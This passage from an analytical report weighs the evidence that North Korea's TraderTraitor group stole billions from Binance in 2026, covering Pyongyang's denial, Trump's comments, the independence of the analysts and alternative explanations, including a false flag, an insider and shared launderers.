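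A theft's difficulty becomes weaker evidence of North Korean involvement as AI helps other thieves more. Anthropic concluded in September that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because individuals and small criminal groups can now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. If Carlsen is right that AI explains the recent leap in technique, another group with the same models might have been able to achieve it too.

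## North Korea's denial and the doubts about the attribution

Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the FBI's accusation in a statement that the state news agency, KCNA, carried on Tuesday 3 November, Korean time. President Trump had already said he didn't know whether North Korea was responsible. Neither cited evidence against the FBI's conclusion, but there are better reasons to doubt it.

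### What Kim Yo Jong said

*North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack* (Kim and Kim, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes her dismissing the accusation as "an absurd rhetoric". She accused Washington of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrime whenever a big international case comes up. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that she also called this a violation of North Korea's sovereignty. She warned that North Korea had "issues to reconsider in diverse aspects" because of American hostility, but did not say what they were.

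Kim Yo Jong insinuated American involvement in the theft, as some cryptocurrency news sites reported, but did not allege it directly. She said the Trump administration had announced last year that it would confiscate stolen cryptocurrency and keep it as a strategic reserve. Anyone who looked at who would end up with the recovered coins, she said, "may get a clue about who is behind the hacking incident". Yonhap's *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) includes these remarks, quoting KCNA's text, while the Associated Press and Xinhua left them out.

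The reserve exists under an order Trump signed in March 2025, which told the government to keep the bitcoin it had confiscated in the reserve and other confiscated coins in a separate stockpile, except for coins that officials can return to identifiable victims. Prosecutors have since asked a court to forfeit about $1.17 billion of the stolen USDC, so the US government may well hold some of the money, at least for a while. But police routinely take possession of stolen goods they recover, so holding the money wouldn't show that the government stole it. If the United States had robbed Binance for the money, it would be strange for about $3.5 billion of it to have escaped the freezes. The federal government also collects more than $10 billion on an average day, so it would have had little reason to take the risk.

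KCNA published a second statement from Kim on 4 November. Xinhua's *DPRK says U.S. continues to send "hostile" signals* (2026) quotes her calling the Binance incident "an extension of Washington's invariable hostile policy". She seems to be objecting to the accusation rather than blaming Washington for the theft itself, though this quotation alone could mean either. In a Spanish text posted by a pro-Pyongyang friendship association, *Declaración de la jefa de departamento del CC del PTC*, Kim (2026) objects to the "supposed" case of hacking by North Korea.

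North Korea has denied most of the earlier attacks that others have blamed on it, including those on Sony Pictures in 2014 and the WannaCry malware of 2017. In August 2026, its foreign ministry dismissed an American-led warning about its hackers as a "stereotyped political accusation", according to Sputnik's *North Korea Rejects US 'Cyber Threat' Claims as Political Smear Campaign* (2026). North Korea would presumably have denied robbing Binance whether or not it did so, so the denial barely changes the probability that it was responsible.

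An offer that others could test would be more informative than a denial alone. After the Sony attack, North Korea proposed a joint investigation, which the United States refused. None of the news agencies reported such an offer this time, and in the passages they quoted, Kim Yo Jong did not dispute any specific address or other piece of evidence.

An official at South Korea's unification ministry told Yonhap that Kim Yo Jong had never before issued a statement on a hacking accusation, and that North Korea's foreign ministry normally issued such replies. *북 김여정 “사이버범죄국 매도 말라”… 대북 제재 의제화 차단* (조, 2026) reports that her statement was interpreted as an attempt to stop cyber theft from becoming a new reason to put pressure on North Korea. The government would have this motive whether or not it was responsible for the theft.

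### "We don't know if it's North Korea"

On 30 October, Trump said the United States was looking into who was behind the hack, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S. Is Looking Into the Binance Hack's Origins* (2026). This matched his government's public position at the time. On Saturday 31 October, he told reporters at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate, "We don't know if it's North Korea," adding that if it was, "we'll talk to North Korea about it". Both Yonhap's *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026) and Kim and Kim place this remark after the FBI's alert. By that evening, saying that the culprit was still unknown no longer matched the government's public position.

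Kommersant's headline, *Трамп оспорил выводы ФБР о причастности КНДР к взлому криптобиржи Binance* (2026), overstates Trump's response to the FBI's findings. It says he disputed them, but he said only that he didn't know. He may not have read the alert, or he may have wanted to protect the chance of a meeting with Kim Jong Un. *북·美 대화 변수된 北해킹… 독자제재 고민한 韓 셈법 복잡* (배, 2026) reports the second interpretation.

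Neither Trump nor the White House appears to have publicly endorsed the FBI's finding by early December. Other parts of the government treated it as settled. On 7 November, a State Department spokesperson called on governments to work together against North Korea's cyber threat, "particularly in light of the recent hack of Binance", according to Yonhap's *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). The Justice Department also blamed North Korean hackers when it announced its court actions later that month.

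If these agencies had privately disagreed about the culprit, they would probably have chosen more careful words. Trump's remark is therefore only slight evidence against the attribution.

### South Korea and Binance

South Korea's foreign ministry said on 2 November that North Korea's cyber activities were a growing threat and that it was working closely with the United States, but it did not announce a finding of its own. Three days later, an official at the unification ministry, which handles relations with the North, said Seoul had not begun discussing sanctions because the circumstances of the theft were still not fully clear. The foreign ministry said separately that it was considering its own cyber sanctions but had not decided.

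An independent attribution from South Korea would be valuable because Seoul watches North Korea closely. But the State Department did not directly answer when Yonhap asked whether Washington had shared its findings with Seoul. South Korea's caution could also be political, since 배 describes its government as trying to cooperate on sanctions without spoiling a possible meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un.

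Binance wrote on 3 November that the FBI's latest information "indicates" North Korean responsibility. It did not say that its own investigators had reached the same conclusion, although they have examined the infected computers. In the same report, Binance described 57 other attempts against it as suspected North Korean attacks, so it is willing to name the country as a suspect itself. It may be waiting for the outside security companies to review its findings, or it may prefer to leave an accusation this serious to a government.

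### The speed of the attribution and the missing evidence

The FBI named TraderTraitor in two days, before Binance had finished working out how the attackers got in. After the Sony attack in 2014, the FBI took more than three weeks to blame North Korea. An attribution made in two days can look like a guess based on the size of the theft and North Korea's reputation.

But investigators can identify a culprit without knowing how he got in. A reused server or address could be enough. The agencies have also had time to notice a mistake, and they were still blaming North Korea on 23 November, more than three weeks after the alert, though officials don't always admit such mistakes.

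Outsiders can't examine the FBI's reasons for blaming North Korea. Kommersant noted that the FBI published more than 600 wallet addresses but no proof of North Korean guilt.

The Sony case is the best reason to give the FBI's attribution of the Binance theft some credence despite these doubts. In December 2014 the FBI published little of its evidence against North Korea, and some security researchers suspected a former employee instead. In 2018, American prosecutors released a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, which used email accounts and internet connections to link the Sony attack to others. The FBI either had much more evidence than it had shown or found it later. However, this is only one case, and no court has tried Park.

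Another concern is that the attackers' self-destruct mechanism may have left investigators with too little evidence. It had less effect on records held outside Binance. Whoever bought the June search advertisement needed an account and a way to pay. The job platform may have logged where the fake project director signed in from, and the company that rented out the malware's server may have kept customer records. American investigators can demand such records from companies under U.S. jurisdiction. Careful hackers use stolen accounts and cards, so the records might not contain a real name, but a stolen card or rented server used in two attacks could help link them.

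### Analysts who may rely on one another

By 3 November, a reader could have counted six sources blaming North Korea (the FBI, the Secret Service, TRM Labs, Chainalysis, ZachXBT and Binance), though some of them were citing or working with others. News coverage could make the number seem larger. The full headline of CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* credits several blockchain intelligence firms, but the summary credits one.

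Agreement among analysts is stronger evidence when each reached the conclusion separately. Suppose three analysts are each wrong in one case out of ten. If they work independently, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. If two of them accept the first one's label for an address, all three will be wrong one time in ten, so their agreement adds no evidence.

The best reply to these doubts is that the FBI probably had evidence the tracing companies lacked, since a company's opinion would be a weak basis for accusing a foreign government. Security companies also don't always fully endorse earlier attributions. Mandiant and CrowdStrike attributed the KelpDAO theft to TraderTraitor with no more than medium confidence, even though LayerZero had already named the group. If the companies reviewing the Binance theft publish their own confidence level, it will be more informative than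 another endorsement of the FBI's conclusion.

### A criminal gang with North Korean methods

A criminal gang could have learned most of the fake-recruiter method from public reports, which is the finding that most helps this theory.

But the gang would also have needed its own malware, access to the signing service and a laundering system ready on the night of the theft, all of which a large criminal group could manage.

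The strongest evidence against the theory that a gang unrelated to North Korea robbed Binance is the address where ZachXBT found coins from both Binance and Bitget. Such a gang could have robbed both exchanges, but then Bitget's chief executive and the analysts who linked the Bitget theft to the Lazarus Group would also have to be wrong.

Ordinary criminals often reveal themselves when they spend stolen money, and no one has reported that happening here. Five weeks is too short a time for the lack of such reports to be strong evidence against ordinary criminals. American police took more than five years to arrest the man who stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016.

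### A false flag

A thief might also have framed North Korea, as hackers have done before. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained a forged technical fingerprint from a Lazarus Group program. The fingerprint records which software tools the programmer used. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the forgery by noticing that the malware referred to a component newer than those tools. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

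The Olympics case shows that a forgery can fool some analysts, and that others can catch it if they have the malware. Nobody has published the Binance malware, so outsiders can't check it the way Kaspersky checked the Olympics malware.

The best public evidence against a false flag is that the attackers wiped traces of the Binance theft. Someone framing North Korea would want investigators to find the planted clues, although the attackers could have destroyed some traces and left others on purpose. Little supports the false flag theory beyond the fact that anyone can send coins to an address that analysts have labelled North Korean.

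### Different thieves with the same launderers

According to Michael Barnhart, Chinese launderers take over TraderTraitor's coins. Another group of thieves could have hired the same launderers, which would explain most of the public on-chain evidence, including ZachXBT's link, without North Korean involvement in the Binance theft.

Shared launderers would not explain the break-in, because launderers don't influence how their clients rob an exchange. Other thieves would have had to choose North Korea's launderers and also happen to use fake interviews with a coding test. Anyone with money and patience could do both, so the coincidence isn't far-fetched, but it makes the theory less likely than it seems from the money trail alone. The fake interviews are the strongest evidence against the theory.

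The first hour of selling would test the attribution better than the later laundering, because the thieves probably made those sales themselves. If the sales resembled TraderTraitor's earlier work, a shared launderer would be a poor explanation for the resemblance. Neither TRM Labs nor Chainalysis has published a comparison limited to that hour.

### An insider

The attackers knew which engineers worked on Binance's wallets and prepared a contract suited to a wallet the signing service could authorise. An employee could have given them this information. In 2025, criminals bribed overseas support staff at another exchange, Coinbase, to hand over customer data.

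Anyone who suspects an insider has to explain why the attack was so roundabout. A wallet engineer with the right permissions would not have needed to infect three colleagues' computers or hijack an AI tool. He might have staged some of this to look like a victim, for example by arranging his own fake interviews and deliberately running the malware. Investigators could check this against the job platform's records and the interviewer's social media account, neither of which he would control.

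Binance's account of the June infection and the September interviews is the strongest public evidence that the thief was not an insider, but so far the public has only Binance's word for it. An exchange might rather blame foreign spies than admit that an employee had robbed it. But Binance would be taking a large risk by inventing interviews while the FBI was investigating.

North Korea could still be responsible if an insider was involved. TraderTraitor could have bribed an employee, or a North Korean IT worker could have been working at Binance under a false identity. Nobody has published evidence of either.

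### Another North Korean group

The FBI could also be right about the country but wrong about TraderTraitor. Other North Korean groups use fake job offers too, and they may share people or tools with TraderTraitor. Such a mistake would matter to security companies deciding which malware to look for, but it would not make Kim Yo Jong's denial true.

The theory that a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor carried out the theft leaves the least unexplained, since it is consistent with the fake interviews, the state's resources and a plausible link to the Bitget money. The strongest evidence against it is the target, because TraderTraitor specialises in large exchanges. AppleJeus is a better candidate than Contagious Interview because it prepared the theft from Drift so patiently.

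### Talks between Washington and Pyongyang

The accusation came at an awkward time for Trump, who met Kim Jong Un three times in his first term and wanted to meet him again. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* noted that the earlier summits had produced no results for him. On 18 August he cut the American role in a military exercise with South Korea and called for talks. Kim Yo Jong dismissed the concession. Trump hoped to see Kim Jong Un in November around the Asia-Pacific summit, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026*.

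Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 31 October, the day of the FBI's alert, that Trump remained open to talks but that no meeting was scheduled. Four days later, in her second statement, Kim Yo Jong ruled out sitting "face to face" with Americans who kept up a policy of confrontation. The Reuters story *North Korea says US talks remain an option* (Heejin Kim, 2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong still counted dialogue among the choices for peace. Hours after her statement, North Korea fired a projectile into the sea off its east coast.

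The chance of a summit was already small before the accusation. Pyongyang had not answered Trump's offer, and a senior South Korean official had said in the last week of October that a summit was unlikely for now. Kim Yo Jong also complained about military drills, sanctions, demands for denuclearisation and an American report on human trafficking, and she could have made all of these complaints without the Binance theft. Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Reuters that Pyongyang would try to use Trump's eagerness for a summit to extract concessions, but probably not in time for November.

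Trump flew home from Asia on 19 November without seeing Kim Jong Un. *Trump wraps up Asia trip without meeting North Korean leader* (Jooheon Kim, 2026) reports that Trump blamed "too many meetings" rather than the theft, and said the relationship was still there. North Korea has not said what it decided to "reconsider", and its threatened "reflective counteraction" could mean almost any weapons test it would have carried out anyway.
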